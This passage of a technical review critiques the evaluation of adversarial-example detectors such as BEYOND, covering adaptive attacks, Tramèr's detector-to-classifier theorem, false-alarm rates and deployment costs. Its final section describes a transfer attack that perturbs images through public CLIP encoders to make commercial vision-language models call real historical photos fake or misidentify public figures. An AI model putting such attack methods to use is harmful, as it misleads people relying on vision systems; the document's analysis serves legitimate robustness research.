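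The third is that the attack breaks BEYOND completely at perturbation budgets above 16/255, which He and colleagues present as proof that BEYOND does not rely on gradient masking. The result also counts against their derivation. If similarity required a small $\delta$, a larger budget should not help an attacker satisfy both tests, but He and colleagues report that both goals become achievable together once the perturbation is large enough. We would expect this if a larger budget lets the attack move the input and its copies to the wrong class together.

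### The weight and the number of copies

BEYOND's AUC depends strongly on $\alpha$, the weight that the attack gives to similarity. The table lists the AUC in per cent for each weight tried.

| Weight $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.03 | 90.58 |
| 1 | 63.91 | 88.49 |
| 10 | 64.57 | 91.61 |
| 20 | 76.15 | 93.10 |
| 50 | 88.56 | 94.05 |
| 100 | 92.53 | 94.37 |

At the attacker's most effective weight, an attacked CIFAR-10 image looks less suspicious than a clean one in about 36% of pairs. For ordinary attacks, the figure was around 1% in the main comparison. Detection works much better on CIFAR-100, and He and colleagues do not explain why. This may be because it's harder to push an image and its copies into one particular class out of 100, but an AUC can't confirm that.

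At very high weights, the attack mostly preserves similarity and neglects the labels, so detection becomes easier again. The scores at weights of 1 and 10 on CIFAR-10 are almost equal, and a weight between them might work better for the attacker than either. An attacker could also choose the best weight separately for each image. The paper doesn't state the budget for this test, so the AUCs are hard to compare with its other results.

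He et al. found, surprisingly, that adaptive attacks at 8/255 were less effective when the detector used fewer copies. Their explanation is that a small set of copies is more varied, while a large set contains many similar copies that give the attack more information about each type of alteration.

Using fewer copies would help the detector only against an attacker who optimises over the detector's own copies alone. Someone attacking a detector with five copies can generate another 45 with the same alterations and average over all 50. A change that works for most of the 50 should also work for most of the five. If the attack did worse against five copies, it was probably not the best attack on that detector, so reducing the number of copies is not a dependable defence.

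### How many attacks BEYOND withstands

He et al. also ran orthogonal and selective descent against BEYOND on CIFAR-10. They report "robust accuracy" as a percentage. Each cell shows it at a false positive rate of 5%, then at 50%.

| System and attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| BEYOND, orthogonal descent | 88.38 / 98.81 | 13.80 / 48.20 |
| BEYOND, selective descent | 79.63 / 97.47 | 8.04 / 40.42 |
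| BEYOND with adversarially trained classifier, orthogonal descent | 96.30 / 99.30 | 94.50 / 97.80 |
| BEYOND with adversarially trained classifier, selective descent | 95.80 / 99.40 | 91.50 / 95.90 |

BEYOND stops most attacks at a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255, but very few at 8/255. The main text gives 13.80% as the worst case, but the appendix reports 8.04% for selective descent. An attacker who tries both methods on every image would leave at most 8.04%, and less if the methods fail on different images.

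"Robust accuracy" in this table appears to mean the share of attacks that fail, regardless of what happens to the clean originals. It cannot mean robust accuracy with detection, because a detector that rejects half of all clean images cannot score above 50% on that measure, and the table contains values up to 99.40%. The other detectors' numbers in the same comparison also equal 100% minus the attack success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues published.

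If the test of BEYOND used one random target class per image, as Bryniarski and colleagues did, an attacker who accepts any wrong label could do much better than the reported results. Selective descent succeeded on 20.37% of images at a perturbation limit of 0.01 and a false positive rate of 5%. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes would succeed on about 87% of images if the attempts were independent. They are not independent, but the true share could still be far above 20%.

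BEYOND compares well with the four older detectors in this benchmark. At a false positive rate of 5%, the next best, DLA, withstood only 17.00% of selective attacks at a perturbation size of 0.01, and all four failed almost completely at 8/255.

Yun and colleagues report that RLT withstood 75.40% of attacks at a budget of 0.01 and 33.70% at 8/255 in the same kind of test, with a false positive rate of 5%. It therefore did worse than BEYOND at the small budget and better at the large one. When they attacked RLT with a plain weighted sum of losses, the 33.70% fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%, so this attack was more effective than one designed for attacking detectors. BEYOND's 13.80% and 8.04% could likewise fall further against an attack that suits it better.

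Here too, the figures for BEYOND are copied from the original paper. Yun and colleagues also claim an advantage over BEYOND under the weighted attack. They report between 44.48% and 54.32% for RLT at a false positive rate of 25%, against 19.45% for BEYOND, but He and colleagues do not state the false positive rate for that 19.45%. If they used their standard 5%, RLT's comparable figures are 20.72% to 23.39%, only slightly higher than BEYOND's.

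Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients and queries only the classifier's output. The unprotected classifier withstood 5.54% of the attacks, and the system with RLT withstood 97.62%. Because SimBA ignores the detector, these results are weak evidence on whether gradient masking protects the detector. A gradient-free attack on the detector's own score would be a better test for both RLT and BEYOND.

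### Adding an adversarially trained classifier

The most impressive results come from using BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, this combination withstands 94.50% of orthogonal attacks, compared with 13.80% for BEYOND with an ordinary classifier. He and colleagues present this as a large improvement in detection. They don't report how often the adversarially trained classifier withstands the same attack on its own, so readers can't calculate how much BEYOND adds.

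The classifier alone might come close to the 94.50% reported for the orthogonal attacks. The best of the paper's four adversarially trained classifiers keeps 66.20% accuracy against AutoAttack, which succeeds if it reaches any wrong class. If only one of the nine wrong classes is reachable for each of the remaining 33.80% of images, an attack with a random target would succeed on about 33.80/9, or 3.8%, of all images, and the classifier would withstand 96.2% of attacks without a detector. With two reachable classes, it would withstand 92.5%. The reported 94.50% falls between these values, but this is a rough estimate, and the paper doesn't specify which trained classifier it used for the orthogonal attacks.

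The results at different thresholds fit this explanation. A useless detector would reject every image, clean or attacked, with the same probability. If a system with such a detector withstood 94.50% of attacks when rejecting 5% of images, its classifier alone would withstand about 94.2%. Rejecting half of all images at random would raise the system's figure to about 97.1%. BEYOND's actual figure at a false positive rate of 50% is 97.80%. For selective descent, the same calculation starts from 91.50% and gives 95.5%, while the actual figure is 95.90%.

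Two points on a curve don't prove that BEYOND contributes nothing, because a weaker classifier with a detector that catches most successful attacks at both thresholds could produce the same numbers. The classifier's score without BEYOND would show whether the detector contributes, but that score is missing. The same baseline is missing for RLT. Yun and colleagues report that RLT with an adversarially trained classifier withstands 93.32% to 93.57% of attacks at 8/255, at a false positive rate of 5%.

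There is clearer evidence of a contribution against AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, because the paper does give both figures.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Robust accuracy alone (%) | With BEYOND (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, smaller network | 66.20 | 84.40 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 64.10 | 81.50 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 64.70 | 83.80 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, larger network | 62.20 | 81.30 |

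BEYOND adds between 17.4 and 19.1 percentage points. For the first classifier, this means recovering a little over half of the images it gets wrong under attack. With an ordinary classifier, BEYOND flagged 93.42% of AutoAttack images at a false positive rate of 5%, so attacks on adversarially trained classifiers seem harder for it to detect. This is probably because fooling such a classifier requires changes that resemble real features of another class, and those changes may also affect the encoder and survive cropping or flipping.

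The AutoAttack results also cast doubt on the 94.50%. An attacker who ignores the detector gets past the best combination on 15.60% of images, while the attacker using orthogonal descent, who knows the detector, succeeds on only 5.50%. The random target may explain this, or there may be differences in the classifier or in how the paper counts errors. But an attacker who knows the detector can also run AutoAttack, so if the two figures describe the same system and budget, the combination withstands attacks on at most 84.40% of images. An untargeted attack that accounts for BEYOND could lower this further.

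### Repairing the input with a self-supervised loss

Two defences from 2021 use self-supervision to repair an attacked image instead of rejecting it, as BEYOND does. Shi and colleagues, in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervision*, train the classifier together with an auxiliary task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Mao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, use a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of the same image have similar embeddings. Like He and colleagues, they start from the observation that an attack on the classifier also disturbs the relations between these embeddings.

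When an image $x'$ arrives, the defence searches for a small correction $v$ that lowers the self-supervised loss $L_s$:

$$\hat v=\arg\min_{\|v\|\le\epsilon_v}L_s(x'+v).$$

The classifier then labels $x'+\hat v$. The correction uses the same kind of gradient steps as an attack, but for defence. It doesn't need the true label, because the loss depends only on the image and its altered copies.

An attacker can respond by finding an image that the classifier mislabels but whose self-supervised loss is already low, so the correction has little to repair. This resembles the attack on BEYOND that moves the input and its copies together. Both groups reported that their defences remained effective in tests against attackers who knew the method.

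In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce et al. tested those claims on a range of defences that run an optimisation for each new image. Under stronger attacks, none significantly improved on a fixed, adversarially trained classifier, and some made the underlying classifier both slower and less robust. He et al. acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks can break both repair methods.

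He and colleagues nonetheless use Mao and colleagues' repair method as their main comparison for adaptive attacks outside the orthogonal-descent benchmark. With an ordinary classifier, Mao and colleagues' method scores 18.97% and BEYOND scores 19.45%, a negligible difference. With an adversarially trained classifier, the scores are 75.09% and 93.20%. Croce and colleagues compared each repair method with the same classifier without the repair, but He and colleagues give no such baseline for the 93.20%.

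## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Detecting an attack is easier than classifying it correctly, but by less than many designers of detectors have assumed. Tramèr proved that a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier just as robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$, although this classifier would be far too slow to use. A claim of robust detection at 8/255 therefore implies a claim of robust classification at 4/255, where researchers know much better what is achievable.

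### From detector to classifier

The theorem concerns robust accuracy with detection, which counts a rejected clean image as an error. Tramèr's construction turns a detector into a classifier that always gives a label. For an input $\hat x$, attacked or not, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
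3. If there is no such image, guess.

The new classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$. To prove this, suppose that an attacker moves a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat x$, and that the classifier gets $\hat x$ wrong. There are three ways this can happen:

- The detector accepted $\hat x$ and mislabelled it. Since $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the detector is not robust on $x$.
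- The detector rejected $\hat x$, and the search found an accepted image $x'$ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

so $x'$ is a successful attack on the detector within its own budget.
- The detector rejected every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. One of these is $x$ itself, and a detector that rejects the clean original fails on it by definition.

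The classifier therefore fails only on images where the detector also fails. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the detector's, because it repeats every label the detector gives.

An invented image with a single colour value shows why the budget halves. The clean image shows a frog and has the value 100, and the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 steps. It labels values from 97 to 103 "frog", rejects 92 to 96 and 104 to 108, and labels everything from 109 upwards "truck". An attacker with half the budget can move the image to 104, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches from 100 to 108, where every accepted value is labelled "frog", so it answers correctly. If the attacker could move the image five steps, to 105, the search would extend to 109 and might return "truck".

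The same relation holds for error-correcting codes, as Tramèr points out. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". One or two wrong digits always produce a mixed message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the closer of the two valid messages. This works if one digit is wrong, but if two digits of 000 are wrong, the result (110, for example) is closer to 111, so the receiver picks the wrong message. Clean images correspond to the valid messages and attacked images to the noisy ones.

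### From classifier to detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for an image that the classifier labels differently. It rejects the input if it finds one and otherwise outputs the label.

Suppose the classifier is robust around a clean image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ to an image $\hat x$ that the classifier mislabels. The point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is close to $x$, so the search from $\hat x$ finds two different labels and the detector rejects $\hat x$. Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but this step requires a midpoint, which exists for the L2 and L-infinity norms but not for every metric.

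This direction lowers clean accuracy because the detector also rejects every clean image whose label an attacker could change within $\epsilon/2$, even if the classifier labels that image correctly. The detector's clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 becomes a detector at 8/255 that labels only 79% of clean images correctly.

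Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For example, Tsipras and colleagues described tasks on which any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some budget $\epsilon$, however much computation it uses. Tramèr writes that detectors then face the same limit at $\epsilon/2$. This appears to be a slip, since his theorem turns a detector robust at $2\epsilon$ into a classifier robust at $\epsilon$, which puts the limit for detectors at $2\epsilon$. Limits on classifiers that arise only because computation is scarce do not carry over to detectors.

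### What 14 detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, so where necessary he estimated it from the error rates they do report:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\ \ge\ 100\%-\text{classifier error}-\text{false positives}-\text{missed attacks}.$$

The subtraction counts some images twice, such as clean images that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects, so the papers' true claims may be even stronger than the estimates.

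One of the detectors, published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021, used a classifier with 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of at most 20%, it missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. By the theorem, there would then be a classifier with 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.0, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. He concluded that the adaptive attack was probably too weak. Raghuram and colleagues also tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an L2 budget of 8.9. This is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

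For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than any known classifier. The exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The table includes the three detectors in the survey that use stored data in ways described earlier.

| Detector | Dataset and norm | Budget | Implied claim (%) | Best classifier at half the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | at least 99 | 72 |
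| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | at least 43 | 36 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | at least 67 | 54 |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. Most are, but one ImageNet detector implied a robust accuracy of only 7%, compared with a known 5%. He attributes the excessive claims mainly to testing detectors on a few fixed attacks and treating the results as if they covered all attacks. Researchers later broke many of these detectors.

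Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no change within the budget can succeed on a given image. Zhang and colleagues certified 39% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier at 4/255, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified 37% for a detector at 8/255. The figures are 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the detector at 16/255. Detection thus tolerated about twice the change at nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less informative here, because with unlimited computation one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. An inefficient classifier with a better certificate would therefore not be surprising.

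### How robust are the best classifiers now?

Tramèr's reference figure for CIFAR-10 at 4/255 was about 79%, achieved by a 2021 classifier from Rebuffi and colleagues that used no external data. Classifiers have improved since, but the main public leaderboard, RobustBench, tests L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 only at 8/255. The best result there rose from 44.04% with a 2018 classifier by Mądry and colleagues to 66.56% with a 2021 classifier and 71.07% with a 2023 one.

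In April 2026 the RobustBench record was 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It belongs to a network trained on 300 million synthetic images, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 robust classifiers from this leaderboard, none published after 2024, and gives the record as 75.28%. That figure is for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues after training. RobustBench has since lowered it to 73.10%, because an attack that replaces the gradient of the added operation with a usable substitute succeeded more often than AutoAttack. Even a standard test of a plain classifier can therefore overestimate robustness by about two percentage points.

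The record holder's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its 93.68% on clean images, since a smaller budget can't help the attacker. For a rough estimate, we can use an older classifier, Rebuffi and colleagues' best entry without external data, which has 88.50% accuracy on clean images and 64.58% at 8/255. If the 79% is that network's accuracy at 4/255, halving the budget recovers about 60% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The same recovery would give the current record holder about 86% at 4/255.

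Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy at 8/255 to level off near 90%, based on curves fitted to many training runs and extrapolated to unlimited data of perfect quality. In a small human study, they also found that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so human accuracy levels off near 90% too. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with more than 90% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 would imply that there is a classifier that beats people at 8/255.

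### BEYOND's implied classifier

Neither Tramèr nor He and colleagues apply the theorem to BEYOND, but the published figures are sufficient to do so. On CIFAR-10, the standard classifier mislabels 8.47% of clean images. With a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, BEYOND misses 17.20% of PGD attacks. The estimate of its robust accuracy with detection is

$$100-8.47-5-17.20=69.33\% .$$

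If PGD were the worst possible attack, there would be an inefficient classifier with about 69% robust accuracy at 4/255. This is below Tramèr's 79%, so his comparison gives no reason to doubt the claim. The same calculation for AutoAttack, where BEYOND misses 6.58% of images, would give about 80%, slightly above Tramèr's figure. PGD is the right choice because robust accuracy depends on the worst attack, and BEYOND misses PGD most often of the four attacks tested.

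The 69% is more surprising than a comparison with the record suggests. The classifiers near the top of the leaderboard get their robustness from adversarial training, whereas this system combines an ordinary classifier with an encoder that was never trained on attacks. An ordinarily trained classifier on RobustBench has 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. If a fixed set of crops and colour changes were enough to reach 69% at 4/255, even with a very slow search, that would be a discovery about classification as well as detection.

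Results under adaptive attacks rule this out. At the same budget and false positive rate, BEYOND withstood only 13.80% of orthogonal attacks and 8.04% of selective ones. Because it missed 91.96% of the selective attacks, the three error rates add up to more than 100%, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the implied classifier. The estimate of 69% was about 60 points too high, yet it passed the comparison with the best classifiers. So although the theorem can show that a claim is implausibly strong, a claim that passes the comparison may still be badly wrong.

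BEYOND's result with an adversarially trained classifier looks very different. If its 94.50% against orthogonal attacks at 8/255 were robust accuracy with detection, it would imply that a classifier could correctly classify 94.50% of images under attack at 4/255, which is higher than the record holder's accuracy even on clean images.

But the 94.50% appears to be only the share of attacks that failed. Robust accuracy with detection can't exceed the classifier's clean accuracy, which is at most 92.23% for the adversarially trained classifiers listed in the paper. Subtracting the best listed classifier's 7.77% error, the 5% false positive rate and the 5.50% of attacks that succeed from 100% leaves 81.73%. That would have exceeded the 79% of 2021, but it is below the rough 86% estimate for today's record holder.

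Even 81.73% would be justified only if no other attack did better. If He and colleagues followed Bryniarski and colleagues in giving each image one random target class, an attacker who accepts any of the nine wrong classes could succeed on up to 9 × 5.50 = 49.5% of images. The estimate would then fall to

$$100-7.77-5-49.5=37.73\% .$$

The truth could lie anywhere between these values, or lower if the attack itself was weak.

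A detector that leaves the classifier unchanged can still lower clean accuracy if the clean images it rejects count as errors. Counted this way, BEYOND with the ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy between 86.53% and 91.53%, depending on how many of the rejected images the classifier had already mislabelled. The record-holding robust classifier has 93.68%, although its network is far larger. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 7.59 points less than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture.

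### Can unlimited computation make the difference?

The main objection to using the theorem as a check is that the implied classifier is impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine whole-number options within 4 steps of the original. An exhaustive search would therefore cover up to $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Robust classification may be easy with that much computation, and if so, a strong detector would imply nothing remarkable.

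Tramèr doesn't claim to have ruled this out, but he doubts it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a simple artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more training data, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images while doing much worse on new ones, which suggests that the classifier lacks data. The construction needs no additional training data, and it uses its enormous computation only when labelling an image. Tramèr expects computation at that stage to help less than unlimited computation during training would.

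In a scaling study with plentiful, high-quality synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues found that it was most efficient to increase the size of the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate. They estimate that even with unlimited data, matching human robustness would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Computation during training matters as well as data. But the slow search in the theorem happens at test time, so the study does not show that it would help.

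Existing defences that use extra computation on each input are more relevant. Diffusion purification cleans each input with an image-generating network before classification. *DiffAttack* (2023) tested this defence on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Two classifiers with purification had 76.56% and 75.78% robust accuracy under an earlier attack, and 63.28% and 67.19% under the new one. Both newer figures are below the 79% of the 2021 classifier, which needs no purification.

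The repair method by Mao and colleagues is even closer to Tramèr's construction, since it amounts to a quick, approximate search for an accepted neighbour. It too failed to improve significantly on a fixed, adversarially trained classifier. These failures don't show what an exhaustive search could do, because gradient descent examines only a tiny part of the neighbourhood.

An approximate search could still be useful for testing a detector. Suppose an evaluator attacks an image with a perturbation of up to 4/255, and a gradient search within another 4/255 finds a version that the detector accepts with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, that version is within 8/255 of the clean original, so it is a successful attack on the detector. Each such error by the approximate classifier is direct evidence against the detector, however hard an exhaustive search would be.

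### Patches and AUCs

The theorem applies only if the size of a change obeys the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, usually measured as the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not. Suppose one patch covers 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another covers 5 × 5 pixels in the bottom right. Each changes 25 pixels, but the smallest single square that contains both is the entire image of 1,024 pixels. Two small patches can therefore combine into a change far larger than the sum of their sizes, and the second case of the proof fails. The existence of a robust patch detector does not imply, by this argument, that a robust patch classifier exists.

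Tramèr's estimate uses a detector's false positive rate and its share of missed attacks at the same threshold. An AUC alone doesn't give these two rates, so he left out detectors whose papers report only an AUC. The two invented detectors from the beginning both have an AUC of 92%, but at their best thresholds the two error rates add up to 10% for detector A and 16% for detector B.

A very high AUC does set a crude limit, which follows from the geometry of the curve. At some threshold, the two error rates together are at most

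$$\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUC})}.$$

For an AUC of 92% the limit is 40%, which is too loose to be very useful. BEYOND's AUC of 99.18% against AutoAttack at 8/255 gives a limit of 12.8%. If the classifier was the standard one with an error of 8.47%, this implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 78.7% against that attack, close to the 80% calculated from the detection rate. The limit holds only at the best threshold, and a defender who sets the threshold using only clean images may not find it. Tramèr asks designers of detectors to report robust accuracy with detection directly, which would make these conversions unnecessary.

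## What would a safety-critical classifier need from such a detector?

A safety-critical classifier needs a detector that rarely rejects clean inputs, runs fast enough to be useful and catches the kinds of attack the system will face. The system also needs a safe way to handle rejected inputs. A low false alarm rate is the hardest requirement to meet. At the commonly used rate of 5%, false alarms can outnumber true ones by hundreds to one.

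### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an attacker has altered one in every 10,000 images that a system receives. BEYOND, set to a false positive rate of 5%, flags 93.42% of AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10. Among 10,000 images, it therefore raises 0.93 true alarms on average and about 500 false ones, or 535 false alarms for each true one. If $p$ is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, the general formula is

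$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}=\frac{(1-p)\times\text{false positive rate}}{p\times\text{detection rate}} .$$

The table applies it to the two settings for which He and colleagues report detection rates.

| Share of attacked inputs | False alarms per true alarm at 5% false positives | At 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 53 | 34 |
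| 1 in 10,000 | 535 | 340 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 53,500 | about 34,000 |

A safety-critical classifier would need a detector with a much lower false positive rate; a higher detection rate would hardly help. If one input in 10,000 is attacked, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would raise 500 false alarms per true one, even if it caught every attack. For one false alarm per true alarm, BEYOND would have to keep its detection rate of 93.42% while flagging only one clean image in about 10,700. Its detection rate already drops by five points when the false positive rate is lowered from 5% to 3%.

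Confirming such a low rate would also take a lot of data. Even if the detector flagged no clean images, an evaluator would have to test about 32,000 of them to be 95% confident that the true rate was low enough, and CIFAR-10's test set has only 10,000 images.

Attacks may also come in bursts, which makes the alarms more informative. Suppose a service receives 1,000 unrelated images an hour. Without an attack, it can expect about 50 alarms, give or take 7. If an attacker supplies 100 of the images, the expected number rises to 138. The defender would notice the increase, even though a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. But counting alarms does not help against someone who alters only one patient's scan or one road sign.

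### When clean inputs change

A detector's false positive rate holds only for images like those the defender used to set the thresholds. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists lighting, weather and sensor differences among the changes that vision systems encounter in use. Medical images also vary with the patient population, the imaging protocol and the equipment, so a new scanner can change even the clean images.

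Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean images in good weather and 30% in fog, and a fifth of all images show fog. The average false positive rate is 10%, and the number of false alarms per true alarm doubles to about 1,070. Most of these false alarms occur in fog, when a human driver or a second camera is also least able to take over.

Yun and colleagues showed that resetting the threshold on clean images of the new kind can bring the false positive rate back to about 5%. A hospital could do this by collecting scans from a new scanner before relying on the detector. A vehicle may encounter new conditions without warning, so its designers would need to prepare thresholds for many kinds of weather and a reliable way to choose among them. Resetting the threshold also makes the detector more tolerant, so it misses more attacks.

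BEYOND's published false positive rates come from standard test images. An evaluator could test it under changed conditions with ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Gupta and Passerone describe as containing 75 common corruptions, including noise, blur and weather effects. The evaluator could fix the detector's thresholds on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then count how many corrupted but unattacked images it rejects.

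### The cost of rejection

A vehicle that rejects a camera image is still moving, so it has to brake, rely on other sensors or hand control to a driver. In a hospital, a person has to read the rejected scan. If that takes five minutes and one scan in 10,000 is attacked, the staff spend about 45 hours on alarms for every attack they catch. Rejection is worthwhile only if a successful attack is more than about 536 times as bad as a rejection. This calculation leaves out the ordinary classification errors that the detector may also catch.

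He et al. give autonomous driving and disease diagnosis as reasons for building BEYOND, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. So their results don't show how often a car would brake unnecessarily or how many extra scans a radiologist would have to read.

An attacker may even want the system to reject inputs. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes this threat for certified classifiers that can abstain. An adversary triggers the abstention, and the system then performs worse or becomes unavailable, depending on its fallback. The adversary in that work tampers with the training, but with a detector an ordinary attacked image may be enough. BEYOND rejects 93.42% of AutoAttack images, so good detection also gives an attacker a dependable way to stop the system. The attacker only needs an image that fails one of BEYOND's two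 tests, whether or not it fools the classifier.

Robust accuracy with detection does not measure this harm, because it counts rejecting an attacked image as a success. A system that labelled every clean image correctly and rejected every attacked one would score 100%, even though an attacker could halt it whenever they chose. Where availability matters, an evaluator should also report how often the system still gives the correct label under attack.

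### Running costs

BEYOND runs its encoder 51 times for every input. He et al. compare its computational requirements with those of the latent neighbourhood graph, the repair method by Mao et al., and adversarially trained classifiers of two sizes.

| System | Operations (billions) | Parameters (millions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 1.12 |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | 0.286 | 8.33 | 9.22 |
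| Mao and colleagues | 5.25 | 38.12 | 38.46 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, smaller | 38.8 | 254.44 | 1.21 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, larger | 60.57 | 396.23 | 1.24 |

BEYOND is faster than the graph method because it doesn't compute distances to a stored reference set, and faster than the repair method because it doesn't run an optimisation for each image.

The comparison with the adversarially trained classifiers is less favourable to BEYOND than it appears. He and colleagues multiply the three columns to get an overall figure of 16.5 for BEYOND and 11,945 for the smaller classifier. This exaggerates the difference because more operations usually take more time, so the product counts much of the same computation twice. The 0.715 billion operations are also probably for a single pass through the encoder. Fifty-one passes would require about 36.5 billion, almost as many as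 the smaller classifier's 38.8 billion. The times support this, since BEYOND takes 1.12 seconds, only slightly less than the smaller classifier's 1.21. BEYOND's computation is also added to that of the classifier it protects.

He and colleagues do not state the hardware or how many images the times cover. If the times are per image, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 16 metres before BEYOND finished, 128 metres with the graph method and 534 metres with the repair method. Better hardware could shorten the delay by processing the 51 images in parallel, but the total amount of computation would stay the same. At 30 frames a second, the detector would need 1,530 encoder passes a second. Checking each object in the frame separately, as a pedestrian detector might require, would make that number many times higher.

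### Patches and physical objects

BEYOND's own evaluation covers only attacks bounded in the L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm. An attacker on the street can't change every pixel of a car's camera image by eight intensity levels, but can attach a printed patch to a sign or jacket and change that part of the image by any amount.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against such patches. They used 13 attack methods and 11 networks that locate objects in images, and produced 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. The main test used patches that hide a person from the network. Average precision, which is high when a network finds most of the people with few false detections, was 30.74% without a defence. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.53% on average and 55.79% in the worst case. PAD was almost as good on average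 but took about 30 seconds per image, much too slow for driving.

They also tested printed patches by photographing 30 types at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from many angles. The patches became less effective with distance. The defences performed worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on, which is roughly the view a car's camera would have of a pedestrian directly ahead. Attacks adapted to the defences evaded many of them.

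The 11 defences work by locating the patch, using typical properties of patches or generative models, or certifying the result. None is a neighbourhood detector. Kaul and colleagues tested their reconstruction of BEYOND on digital patches, but their results are little evidence of how it would perform on printed patches seen from different distances and angles.

Printed patches may be hard for BEYOND to detect because they may survive the crops, flips and colour changes it uses to weaken an attack. A physical patch has to keep working as the viewpoint and the light change, so Zheng and colleagues optimise their patches over transformations such as rotation and scaling.

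### Transfer attacks on deployed models

Small-budget attacks have also worked on widely used commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked six vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without access to the models' weights. They ran PGD on several public CLIP encoders, usually for 15,000 steps with a budget of 8/255, to make one image's embedding match that of another image or a text. They then gave the altered image to the commercial models.

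One test used eight photographs of well-known historical events, altered to match the text "fake news". The share of trials in which models called the events fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a version of Gemini 3. Another test used images of ten public figures, each altered to resemble each of the other nine. The four models that would identify people named the intended target in 22.2% to 54.4% of cases. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, almost none of these targeted attacks worked.

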